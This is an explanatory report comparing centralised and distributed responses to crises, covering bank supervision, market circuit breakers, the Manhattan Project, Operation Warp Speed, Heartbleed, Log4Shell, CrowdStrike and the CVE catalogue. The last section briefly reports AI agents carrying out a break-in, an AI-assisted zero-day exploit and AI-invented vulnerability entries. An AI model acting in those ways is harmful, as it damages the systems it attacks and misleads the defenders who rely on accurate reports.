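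A second review reached a similar conclusion about the staff. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, commissioned it from a consulting firm and announced its findings in September 2026. It found that supervisors knew or should have known about the weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the run. Examiners believed that doing nothing was safer for them personally than taking the wrong action, and it was unclear who had the authority to decide.

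The 2023 review partly blames a shift towards lighter supervision after a 2018 law, while Bowman says the changes that followed that law did not cause the delay. Both reviews have weaknesses as evidence. Federal Reserve staff wrote the first in under seven weeks. The Federal Reserve has not released the second in full, and *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026) reported doubts about its neutrality before the review appeared. But GAO, which is independent of the Federal Reserve, also found that supervisors had been too slow to escalate. It found the same fault at the FDIC, which did not substantially downgrade Signature Bank until the day before the bank failed.

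Saphir (2023) reported in *TIMELINE-Silicon Valley Bank and Fed supervisors* that the examiners' warnings stayed secret until after the bank failed. There was a good reason for this, since publishing a warning about a bank can start a run. But the secrecy also meant that newspapers and depositors didn't know enough to press for faster action if the supervisors hesitated.

A single decision-maker might have announced the weekend guarantee a day sooner. Firmer supervision could have given the bank up to a year to fix its problems, although it might have failed even under tougher requirements.

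### Stops agreed in advance

Congress had tried to prevent this kind of hesitation. Under a 1991 law, regulators must take specific steps when a bank's capital, its cushion against losses, falls below fixed levels. The Government Accountability Office said in 2011 that capital falls too late to give much warning, and recommended adding other triggers. Regulators considered the idea but did not adopt it. Silicon Valley Bank's capital looked adequate until the run, partly because the rules let it leave out losses on bonds it hadn't sold. Under the rules in force before 2019, its reported capital would have been $1.9 billion lower.

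Stock exchanges have a simpler version, the circuit breaker, which American markets introduced after the crash of October 1987. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., exchanges halt all trading in shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% before then brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Nobody has to decide whether the fall is justified or approve the restart.

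The 7% limit stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as investors realised how serious Covid-19 was. On the first three days, the halt came within minutes of the opening. The pauses gave traders time to check prices and find buyers, but they didn't end the panic, and the index fell 12% on 16 March despite the halt. The remedy came from a central authority, the Federal Reserve, which promised on 23 March to buy as many government bonds as necessary. The index reached its lowest point that day.

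A circuit breaker avoids deliberation on the day of a crash, but regulators and exchanges have to agree on its limits beforehand. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell about 9% and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The limits then in force began at 10%, so they never applied. Regulators and exchanges took almost three years to bring in the present limits.

Designers of automatic stops, whether for stock markets or AI training runs, also have to consider how people will behave as the limit approaches. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the limits were so close together, investors who saw the first halt rushed to sell before the second. The market closed early that day and again on 7 January, after less than half an hour. China's securities regulator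 suspended the rule that evening.

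## From the Manhattan Project to Operation Warp Speed

People who want a single state-led AI project often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. A more recent example is Operation Warp Speed, which helped bring Covid-19 vaccines to Americans in 2020. Both programmes moved fast once the US government had committed to them, but the government took about four months to commit to the vaccine programme and more than three years to commit to the bomb.

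### The slow start of the bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that he believed Germany was working on them. Roosevelt was preoccupied with events in Europe, and the letter didn't reach him until 11 October, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official US Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010). He then set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. It recommended buying graphite and uranium oxide for experiments, and in February 1940 the government spent its first money on the problem, $6,000. University laboratories did most of the research that year, largely with money from private foundations.

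Decisions at the top could be very quick. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who went on to lead America's wartime research, won Roosevelt's approval for a new science committee in less than ten minutes. The committee took over Briggs's group. But Bush had no good evidence that anyone could build a bomb in time to affect the war. Two scientific reviews in May and July 1941 disappointed him. According to the first, no bomb could be expected before 1945, which turned out to be correct.

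The evidence came from Britain, where a group of scientists called the MAUD Committee had been studying the question since spring 1940. In July 1941 they estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be enough for a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that one could be ready in about two years. They sent their report to Washington and heard nothing for several weeks. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew over to find out why. According to the Nuclear Museum, he discovered that Briggs had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his own committee. Oliphant then went to Ernest Lawrence, who ran a leading physics laboratory at Berkeley and helped get his message to Bush.

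According to Gosling, Bush, who was Briggs's superior, had already received a draft of the report in July through an American liaison office in London. If so, by leaving the report in his safe, Briggs kept the news from the scientists on his committee but not from the whole government. Oliphant and Lawrence probably did more to pressure Bush than to inform him.

Bush briefed Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 and got permission to move quickly, but only on research. After an American study confirmed the main British conclusions, Bush decided that Briggs's group was "not properly organized" for an all-out effort, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 account. Roosevelt approved the plans in a handwritten note on 19 January 1942, 29 months after Einstein's letter and six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

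Bureaucracy accounts for only some of those months. Chemists at Berkeley didn't identify plutonium, the other material that could fuel a bomb, until February 1941. But scientists might have learned such things sooner if the government had spent more than a few thousand dollars at the beginning.

### What changed under Groves

The Army took over most of the work in the summer of 1942, but at first this made little difference. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, put off buying an excellent site for factories in Tennessee to study it further. The Army and the scientists ran parallel organisations, and nobody could settle their disagreements. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in command of the whole project. Within two days he had acted to obtain the site and secured a higher priority rating for scarce materials.

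Marshall and Groves were both Army engineers considering the same land, so the change of commander mattered as well as the change of structure. A central authority could be led by someone like Marshall, though its advocates tend to imagine someone like Groves in charge.

Groves sped up the scientists mainly by setting deadlines. In October 1942, the Chicago laboratory was still debating how to design a reactor for making plutonium. Groves left the choice to the scientists but gave them a week to make it. He told them that wrong decisions were better than none and that they should pursue more than one design if no single one stood out.

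He followed the same principle on a much larger scale. Only about one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235, and chemistry can't separate it from the rest because all the atoms react alike. Engineers instead had to use a weight difference of about 1%. They could bend a beam of atoms with magnets, push uranium gas through a porous barrier or spin it in a centrifuge. The alternative was to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium in a reactor. In May 1942 a scientific committee couldn't tell which of the four methods was best, so it recommended developing all of them. That November, Groves and his colleagues dropped the centrifuge and chose to build full-scale factories for the other three without building pilot plants first.

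On 1 December 1942 Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plant. The first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, on which plutonium production depended, took place in Chicago the next day. Roosevelt approved the full programme on 28 December. The first test explosion followed two and a half years later, on 16 July 1945. By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion, very roughly $40 billion in today's money.

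Skipping the pilot plants led to equipment failures and delay. From October 1943 the first magnetic separation units leaked, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited their magnets. Groves visited on 15 December and shut down the first set. The first four sets did not all run together until April 1944, four months late. The gas method still had no usable barrier. Groves responded by combining the methods, so that each factory would enrich what another had partly enriched.

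### What the commander didn't know

Some of the project's most useful help came from people Groves didn't control. Roosevelt had ordered the Navy left out of the bomb programme, but Philip Abelson, a Navy scientist, kept working on a fourth way of separating uranium, which used hot and cold pipes. Briggs's committee had rejected it in 1940, and Bush had thought it too slow to matter much. By spring 1944 the main factories were in trouble, and Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory designing the bomb, wrote to Groves about Abelson's work, which Groves hadn't kept up with. Groves rapidly had his own version built, and by early 1945 it was supplying slightly enriched uranium to the other factories. If Groves had controlled all American uranium research, he might well have closed Abelson's project to save money and staff.

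DuPont's independence helped too. The company was reluctant to take part, and it agreed to work for costs plus one dollar because people had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. Its engineers put many spare tubes into the reactors in Washington State, though some of the project's scientists thought this too cautious. In September 1944 the first reactor started well but shut down within about two days because xenon, a by-product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons needed to sustain it. The spare tubes let operators add enough uranium to overcome the effect, and the reactor delivered its first irradiated uranium on Christmas Day.

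A third case concerns safety. In November 1942 a committee overseeing the research learned that Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago work, was building the experimental reactor under the stands of a university sports ground in the middle of the city. He had told neither the committee nor Groves. Groves and a group of scientists spent several days satisfying themselves that a runaway reaction was very unlikely, and let the work continue. They were right, but everyone who judged the risk belonged to the project, and the people of Chicago knew nothing about it.

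### Buying vaccines before they worked

The government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health and defence departments, on 15 May 2020. Moncef Slaoui, a former vaccine executive, was chief science adviser, and Gustave Perna, an Army general, was chief operating officer. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes the programme's strategy as a diverse portfolio. Officials backed six vaccines that used three technologies, in case any one of them failed. Two used messenger RNA, which gives cells instructions for making a protein found on the coronavirus. Two carried similar instructions inside a harmless virus, and two contained the protein itself. Only the last technology had already produced a licensed vaccine.

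The government ordered 100 million doses of each vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked. GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) gives the terms:

| Company | Technology | First order | Payment before authorisation | FDA authorisation by 27 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | Messenger RNA | $1.95 billion | No | 11 December 2020 |
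| Moderna | Messenger RNA | $1.2 billion | Yes | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Harmless virus | $1 billion | Yes | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Harmless virus | $1.2 billion | Yes | None |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Yes | None |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | Yes | None, and final trials not yet begun |

These orders let companies manufacture "at risk", producing a vaccine in bulk while trials were still running. If the trials failed, the doses would be worthless. A company would normally wait because it would bear the loss, but the government took on much of that risk. By March 2021, it had committed at least $20 billion to the whole effort.

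The companies saved further time by overlapping their trials. Every company that had reached the final stage by January 2021 had started that stage before finishing the first one, though all had checked early safety results in a small group. One company took three weeks to review data that it would normally have studied for six months.

The military mostly provided practical help. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and the defence department lent 16 people to check quality at two manufacturing sites. Officials also hurried equipment through customs and arranged visas for foreign technicians.

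Operation Warp Speed officials had a stronger tool in the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets federal agencies put their orders ahead of those from a supplier's other customers. By December 2020 they had used it on 18 supply contracts, and most of the vaccine companies found this helpful. But giving some orders priority doesn't produce more glass vials or chemicals, and GAO reported that makers of flu vaccines and other medicines were losing supplies as a result. Janssen's representatives also warned that giving priority ratings to several vaccine makers could encourage stockpiling. The health department blamed worldwide demand for most of the shortages.

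### The shortfall of December 2020

Americans received their first vaccinations on 14 December 2020, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Slaoui later said the programme had done in six months what normally takes seven years (WGCU News, 2021). Officials had promised to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year. GAO found that by 30 December the government had distributed about 12.4 million doses, of which health workers had given only 2.8 million.

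The Washington Times (2020) reported that Perna blamed the weather, the holidays and poor planning by the states. The people GAO interviewed gave a different account. State and local officials often didn't know how many doses would come or when, which made it hard to book staff and halls. Federal planners had dealt mainly with the states, so some city and county health departments had missed the planning exercises. In the second week, states got fewer doses than they expected. In September, GAO had asked for a timetable for a national distribution plan. Before vaccinations began, the government had made about $340 million available to states and cities for preparations, compared with some $13 billion committed to the whole programme by the end of the year.

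Local health departments were also short of staff and busy with the pandemic, so better information would not have solved everything. Slow reporting also explained part of the gap, because a vaccination could take four or five days to appear in the national figures. Still, the central office did best at the stages it could buy or order, and worst where it depended on thousands of clinics it had barely consulted.

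Vaccinations soon sped up. Law360's *Watchdog 'Deeply Troubled' By Gaps In Feds' Vaccine Rollout* reports that health workers had given 11.1 million doses by 14 January. By 27 March they had given 147.8 million, about 82% of those distributed. Production had also fallen behind. By the end of January, the two companies with authorised vaccines had released only 32% of the doses they owed by the end of March.

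### Where the speed came from

Comparing Pfizer with Moderna partly tests what central direction added. Pfizer took no federal money for development and refused to let government staff observe its factories. Moderna received both development money and close supervision, yet Pfizer won authorisation a week earlier. In March 2021 Pfizer supplied just over half of the doses the government distributed.

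But Pfizer could afford to pay for its own trials, while Moderna had never brought a product to market. Pfizer also had a guaranteed buyer for $1.95 billion worth of vaccine, and its partner BioNTech had a grant of up to €375 million from the German government. The comparison therefore suggests that a rich company didn't need supervision to be fast, but it provides little evidence about whether the company needed the order. Pfizer's independence also kept government officials from foreseeing its production problems, and Slaoui said afterwards that he wished the company had been more open.

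Much of the work also predated Operation Warp Speed. The first human trials began in March 2020, two months before the programme was announced, and all six companies used earlier experience with their technologies. One had already done more than ten animal safety studies on other vaccines of the same type. The Manhattan Project likewise started with years of published physics, including the discovery of fission in Berlin, and with British calculations.

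Central government has a stronger claim to credit for funding on this scale. Few private investors would pay to build several factories expecting most to be useless, but a government that needs only one success reasonably can. Suppose each vaccine has a one-in-three chance of working in time. The chance that at least one of six independent vaccines works is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or 91%. If the six are three pairs, and the vaccines in each pair succeed or fail together because they share a technology, only three outcomes are independent and the chance falls to 70%.

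Warp Speed had contracts with six different companies, but two of them shared a hidden weakness. Janssen and AstraZeneca both relied on Emergent BioSolutions to make their vaccines in the United States, and in early 2021 contamination at Emergent's Baltimore plant ruined up to 15 million doses of Janssen's. The defence department had lent quality inspectors to manufacturers including Emergent. The weakness resembled that of Europe's laboratories, which had unknowingly shared contaminated suppliers.

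Competition made funding several approaches at once more valuable. In 1942 the laboratories working on uranium knew that Groves would soon drop some of their methods, and Gosling thinks this competition added to their urgency. The vaccine companies competed for sales and prestige. In both programmes, one authority provided money and scarce materials while several teams competed. This doesn't fit either side of the usual argument very well, because the authority didn't need to know which team was right.

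Command seems to have mattered most where people were stuck. Groves broke deadlocks over land, materials and reactor designs that scientists alone had not resolved. Judging by other countries' wartime programmes, he and his budget seem to have made a difference. German scientists also studied fission, but their government never formed a coherent strategy. Britain had much of the best theory but couldn't spare the resources. Warp Speed, by contrast, was more like a very large customer than a commander. The companies owned most of the patents and know-how, and the government couldn't order one of them to share its formula just because it wanted more doses.

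### Manhattan Projects for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an effort led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific research with AI. In his order, he called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". By July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

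That is about $18 million per project, while each of Warp Speed's first orders was worth at least $1 billion. The Genesis Mission uses AI to help many kinds of research and has no single product to deliver, so it resembles the Manhattan Project more in rhetoric than in organisation. The administration has not put AI developers under one command either. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the administration announced an executive order and an agreement with the industry in September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

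Commentators disagree about comparing AI development to the Manhattan Project. Malmgren (2026) adopts the comparison in *AI is Trump’s Manhattan Project*, while Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. The historian Adam Tooze (2026) also rejects the comparison in a *Financial Times* column. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would respond if the United States tried to gain a decisive advantage, perhaps by sabotaging the project or escalating the conflict. A large state project would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres.

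The Manhattan Project was hard to protect even in wartime. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined its main laboratory with the British team, had been passing nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union since 1942. In 1945 American officials estimated that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviets in building the factories for a bomb. The Soviets carried out their first successful test in 1949.

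The project also outlasted the fear of a German bomb that had prompted it. In 1944 an Allied intelligence mission established that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb, but the work continued, now with Japan as the likely target. Harry Truman, who would decide whether to use the weapon, had learned little about it as vice president and received his first full briefing 13 days after Roosevelt died. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. An official committee rejected the idea within weeks. Because the project was secret, the scientists couldn't take their case to Congress or the newspapers.

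## Repairing Heartbleed and Log4Shell

No authority is in charge of repairing the software that the internet runs on. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its makers never intended, such as reveal passwords. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. One team usually writes the patch, but everyone who runs the program has to install it, so some users stay exposed long after others are safe.

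Researchers who find a vulnerability often follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. They tell the program's developers privately, give them time to write a patch, and publish the details once the patch is ready. Attackers can then study the patch to learn what it fixes, so users have to install it before attackers exploit the vulnerability.

### Two discoveries in twelve days

OpenSSL is free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was about 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory.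 That might include passwords or the secret keys that protected the site's traffic.

For two years, nobody reported the flaw in OpenSSL later named Heartbleed. Then two teams found it within twelve days of each other, according to *The Matter of Heartbleed* by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues. Neel Mehta of Google discovered it on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers that day but didn't tell OpenSSL's developers until 1 April. Codenomicon, a security firm, found the flaw on 2 April and told Finland's national cyber security centre the next day. The Finnish centre contacted the developers on 7 April. Once the developers knew two groups had found the flaw, they published a patch within hours.

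The second discovery was a good reason to stop waiting, since a third finder might have been a criminal. But because of the haste, some makers of operating systems had less than a day's warning, and others, along with the network equipment companies Cisco and Juniper, learned of the flaw only when the public did. Durumeric and colleagues think this poor coordination delayed patching. A central coordinator could have kept a list of whom to warn, although warning more organizations makes a leak more likely.

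### Where patching stalled

Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Heartbleed initially affected 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular. At least 44 of the top 100 sites were vulnerable, but only five still were after 22 hours, and none were after 48. The researchers recorded the first attempted attack less than 22 hours after the bug was disclosed. They found no earlier attacks in stored traffic from four networks, though their records covered only some of the two years before disclosure.

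Smaller sites patched more slowly. Two days after publication, about 11% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Patching slowed sharply after two weeks, and 3% remained vulnerable in early June. Because attackers might have stolen a site's secret key, the site also needed a new key and a new certificate, the document that confirms the key belongs to the site. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, 73% installed the patch within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. One in seven of those kept the old key, so the new certificate gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

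Concentrated control let a single operator repair thousands of machines at once, but it also left those machines vulnerable until the operator acted. Two days after Heartbleed was made public, ten network operators, mostly companies that host machines for other people, had 57% of the vulnerable servers but only 9% of all encrypted servers. Two weeks after publication, on 22 and 23 April, a few of these operators patched so many machines that the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in one day.

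The researchers then tested whether a warning would help. Three weeks after publication, they looked up the operators of about 150,000 servers that were still vulnerable and randomly divided the operators into two groups. They emailed the first group on 28 April and the second nine days later. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had patched at least one machine, compared with 26.8% of the second, which had not yet been emailed, so the warning increased patching by nearly half.

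All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed. Most explained that they didn't control the vulnerable machines or that their own scans had missed them. People who answer surveys are probably more careful than average, but these answers suggest that some of the delay came from not knowing which machines needed repair. A university could help with that even if it couldn't order anyone to act. But repairs in both groups levelled off at about 57%, and an authority that could order repairs or disconnect servers might have dealt with more of the rest.

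### Sixteen days to a patch

Log4j is free software that records what other programs do, and developers have built it into thousands of products. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation. In 2013 they accepted a feature that let an entry in the record trigger a request to another computer. This created the flaw known as Log4Shell. An attacker who got the right line of text into the record, for example by typing it into a login form, could make the server download and run hostile code.

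The dates below come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). President Biden created the board to study serious cyber incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects the US government's civilian networks.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, in China, reports the flaw privately to Apache |
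| 29 November | Apache's volunteers begin reviewing a fix, in public view |
| 9 December | A Chinese security company posts about the flaw, and reports of attacks appear on Twitter |
| 10 December | Apache releases the first patch, and CISA urges everyone to install it |
| 14 December | A second patch fixes another flaw that lets attackers run code |
| 17 December | CISA's emergency directive gives civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the problem |
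| 18 and 28 December | Third and fourth patches fix further flaws |

The volunteers took 16 days to publish a patch, and the directive followed a week later. That delay probably mattered less than it seems, because CISA had already added Log4Shell on 10 December to its list of flaws that federal agencies must fix.

The volunteers may have lost their head start because they worked in the open. On 6 December they published a test version of the patch. The board thought it reasonable to suspect that the Chinese company had worked out the flaw from this version, but couldn't confirm it. Once the news was out, attackers and researchers moved faster than they had with Heartbleed. One technology company saw a surge of scanning for vulnerable systems within two hours.

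### What the review board found

The board thought many people had done their jobs well, yet organisations still struggled. Those that responded best already knew where they used Log4j. Many others had to search for it, because it was often buried inside products they had bought, and Apache had no list of users. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on the problem, roughly a year's work for 16 people. Some organisations had lists of the components in their software, but none that the board consulted had used such a list to find Log4j.

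The thousands of companies that depended on Log4j all relied on the same few volunteers, so they were less independent than they looked. The board concluded that a security expert could have spotted the flaw in 2013 if the project had been able to afford a review. It recommended more money and central support for free software of this kind.

Many defenders first heard of the flaw on Twitter and soon had more advice than they could read. Each new patch added to the confusion about which version to install. On 13 December CISA opened a website with guidance and a public list of vulnerable products, to which outside researchers contributed. Defenders valued having one trusted source, though some noted that people on social media had occasionally published information sooner.

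CISA could give orders only to civilian federal agencies. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, warned companies that it might take legal action against those that failed to protect customers' data from Log4Shell. The FTC hadn't coordinated the warning with CISA, but anecdotal reports suggest that it prompted many companies to act. CISA had the expertise and the FTC had the power to punish, and neither had to be in charge of the other.

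The damage was smaller than many experts had predicted. By July 2022 the board knew of no significant Log4Shell attack on critical infrastructure. It admitted that nobody collected reliable figures, because victims mostly didn't have to report attacks. It also expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer".

### China's two-day rule

Alibaba Cloud's engineer followed normal practice, but the company may have broken a Chinese regulation. Since 2021, China has required companies to report vulnerabilities in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovering them. Log4j was Apache's software, but the rule could apply because Alibaba used it in its products. According to the Chinese government, the company informed the ministry on 13 December, 19 days after telling Apache and three days after the first patch.

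Later that month, Chinese and Western media reported that the ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership on cyber threats with Alibaba Cloud because the company had reported Log4Shell too late. The Cyber Safety Review Board couldn't verify the reason. In July 2022 a Chinese diplomat gave the board a statement in which the ministry praised Alibaba's discovery and didn't mention a penalty.

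Early reporting is reasonable, since it lets a ministry prepare hospitals and power companies for attacks. The rule doesn't appear to stop researchers from telling the developers. But the board worried that the Chinese government could use unpatched flaws to break into other people's systems, and that fear of punishment might discourage researchers from reporting flaws abroad. Any government that both protects and attacks networks has this conflict of interest. An AI authority might have it too if it received early reports of dangerous capabilities and also served the armed forces.

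### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

Log4Shell would have been much easier to repair if one organisation could have updated every copy of Log4j at once. The security company CrowdStrike could do this with its own software, which runs deep inside Windows. The company regularly sends the software new data files so that it can recognise the latest methods of attack.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file. Its software was written to take 20 pieces of data, but the file supplied 21, which made Windows crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that an automatic check should have rejected the file but had a bug. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of those running Windows.

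CrowdStrike noticed the problem, decided what to do and acted in less time than the FAA or the FDA took to decide anything in the earlier cases. But withdrawing the file didn't help machines that had already crashed. Technicians at first had to repair them manually, and CrowdStrike introduced automated methods only on 22 July, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By 24 July more than 97% of the Windows machines running its software were online, and by 29 July about 99% were, which is within the normal range. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so the affected machines recovered more slowly than the figures suggest.

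The error was hard to undo because it disabled the machines that needed to receive the fix. A bad decision by a central authority is similarly hard to correct if it silences the people who would report the damage.

CrowdStrike could have limited the harm without giving up central control. It already released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Data files went to everyone at once because they were meant to arrive quickly. If the company had sent the faulty file to one machine in a hundred and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The same wait would have delayed a useful file for the other 99% of machines. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for data files and given customers more control over them.

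A single point of failure makes everyone fail together, though it doesn't necessarily make failures more common. Suppose one company protects all of a country's hospitals and has a 2% chance each year of sending out a disastrous update. If five equally careful companies each protected a fifth of the hospitals, the average number of hospitals affected per year would be the same. If the companies' mistakes were independent, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would rise from 2% to almost 10%, but the chance of all five failing in the same year would be only about three in a billion.

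A country that can move patients when a fifth of its hospitals are down should therefore prefer five companies. It should also check what they have in common, because five companies that all used Log4j would not have been independent.

### The shared catalogue

Defenders who work separately need to know they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for Log4Shell. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the catalogue with money from CISA, and hundreds of other organisations can assign numbers. Security tools around the world depend on it.

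On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. The contract had been worth about $40 million the year before, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). If it had expired, the website would have stayed up, but MITRE would have added no new entries. On the morning of 16 April the programme's board announced a new non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to continue the work. By that afternoon MITRE had said the government had found more money.

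The government had extended the contract by 11 months. The Record reported that CISA later appeared to assert control over the programme, while the foundation wanted CISA to be one of several contributors. In March 2026, CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract to remove the approaching deadline. Its sources said the money now seemed to come from a protected line in CISA's budget. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports that CISA has since produced a new framework for the programme.

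Rival catalogues would work badly here, although a second supplier is the usual remedy for a single point of failure. If five catalogues gave the same flaw five different numbers, defenders would waste time matching them. The weakness was having only one sponsor, and several governments or companies could share the cost of a single catalogue. The board said its members had worried about this dependence for years, yet they announced an alternative only when the money was about to run out.

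### Flaws found in bulk

Both defenders and attackers use AI models, which can now find large numbers of vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and attack. Google has also reported the first case it knows of in which an attacker had a zero-day exploit probably developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is a way of attacking a flaw that has no patch yet. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented that. AI agents can also carry out attacks themselves, as they did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

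The catalogue has grown much faster than expected. DefectDojo, a company that sells security tools, notes in its blog post *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* that FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, had forecast 66,000 new entries for 2026. The total passed that figure in September. By 18 November it had passed 100,000, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. If both sources counted the same way, entries arrived between 1.6 and 2.9 times as fast in the autumn as earlier in the year.

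After a flaw is assigned a number, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, adds details in a separate database, such as how severe the flaw is and which products it affects. In 2025 it did this for nearly 42,000 entries, 45% more than in any previous year. With more than twice as many arriving in 2026, NIST faced a queue that would grow without limit. In April it stopped trying to analyse every entry and began giving priority to flaws that attackers are known to use, software used by the federal government and other critical software. It expected these to make up 15–20% of entries. For 100,000 entries, that would be 15,000 to 20,000, well within its capacity.

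This is a sensible way to run an overloaded office, but it leaves most entries without the central analysis that defenders used to rely on. In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In response, the Institute for Security and Technology proposed four structural changes in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*.

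More entries don't always mean more danger. Participants at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July stressed that the danger depends on whether attackers can use a flaw and whether the affected systems are exposed. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 catalogue entries from one source and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented entries still reached the US government's database because so many organisations can add entries and too few people check them.

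Volunteers are also under pressure. The forum's participants said the growing number of reports was adding to the work of checking and repairing flaws. If a maintainer needed two hours to check each of JFrog's 55 entries, checking them all to find the one real flaw would take 110 hours, or almost three weeks of full-time work. It is less clear how many volunteer projects have fallen behind, but Log4j's maintainers needed 16 days to repair a single flaw, even with a detailed and accurate report.

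Attackers often don't wait for the patch. Mandiant, Google's security investigation business, reported in March 2026 that attacks on a flaw began on average seven days before its patch came out, according to Analytics Drift. A few very early attacks can skew an average like this. If attackers started using nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the average would still be seven days before the patch. The figure also comes from real break-ins, so it leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever exploits.

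Still, even the large sites that patched Heartbleed within a day would have been too late to stop an attack that began a week before the patch. Operators can sometimes protect themselves before a patch arrives. During Log4Shell, some deleted the vulnerable file, filtered their traffic or disconnected machines, all without needing anyone else's consent.

deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI eventually to make code much harder to attack, after a dangerous period of transition. Much will depend on whether AI speeds up repair as well as discovery. A model that writes a patch in an hour would have saved Log4j's volunteers about two weeks, but it wouldn't have told their users where the vulnerable copies were.

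## How companies handled sudden supply and demand shocks

A head office has more power over its company's plants than any government agency had over the users of Log4j. It can give orders, move staff and replace managers who disobey. Many companies still leave important decisions to plant managers or suppliers, and in a crisis this sometimes works better than central command.

### The valve that stopped Toyota

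Early on Saturday 1 February 1997, a fire at a factory in Kariya, Japan, owned by the car parts maker Aisin Seiki, destroyed the production lines for a small brake valve within five hours. Almost every Toyota used the valve, and only Aisin supplied it. Both companies practised just-in-time production, in which parts arrive shortly before workers need them, so they had only two or three days' stock. Replacing the specialised machines could take months. By Tuesday nearly all of Toyota's plants had shut.

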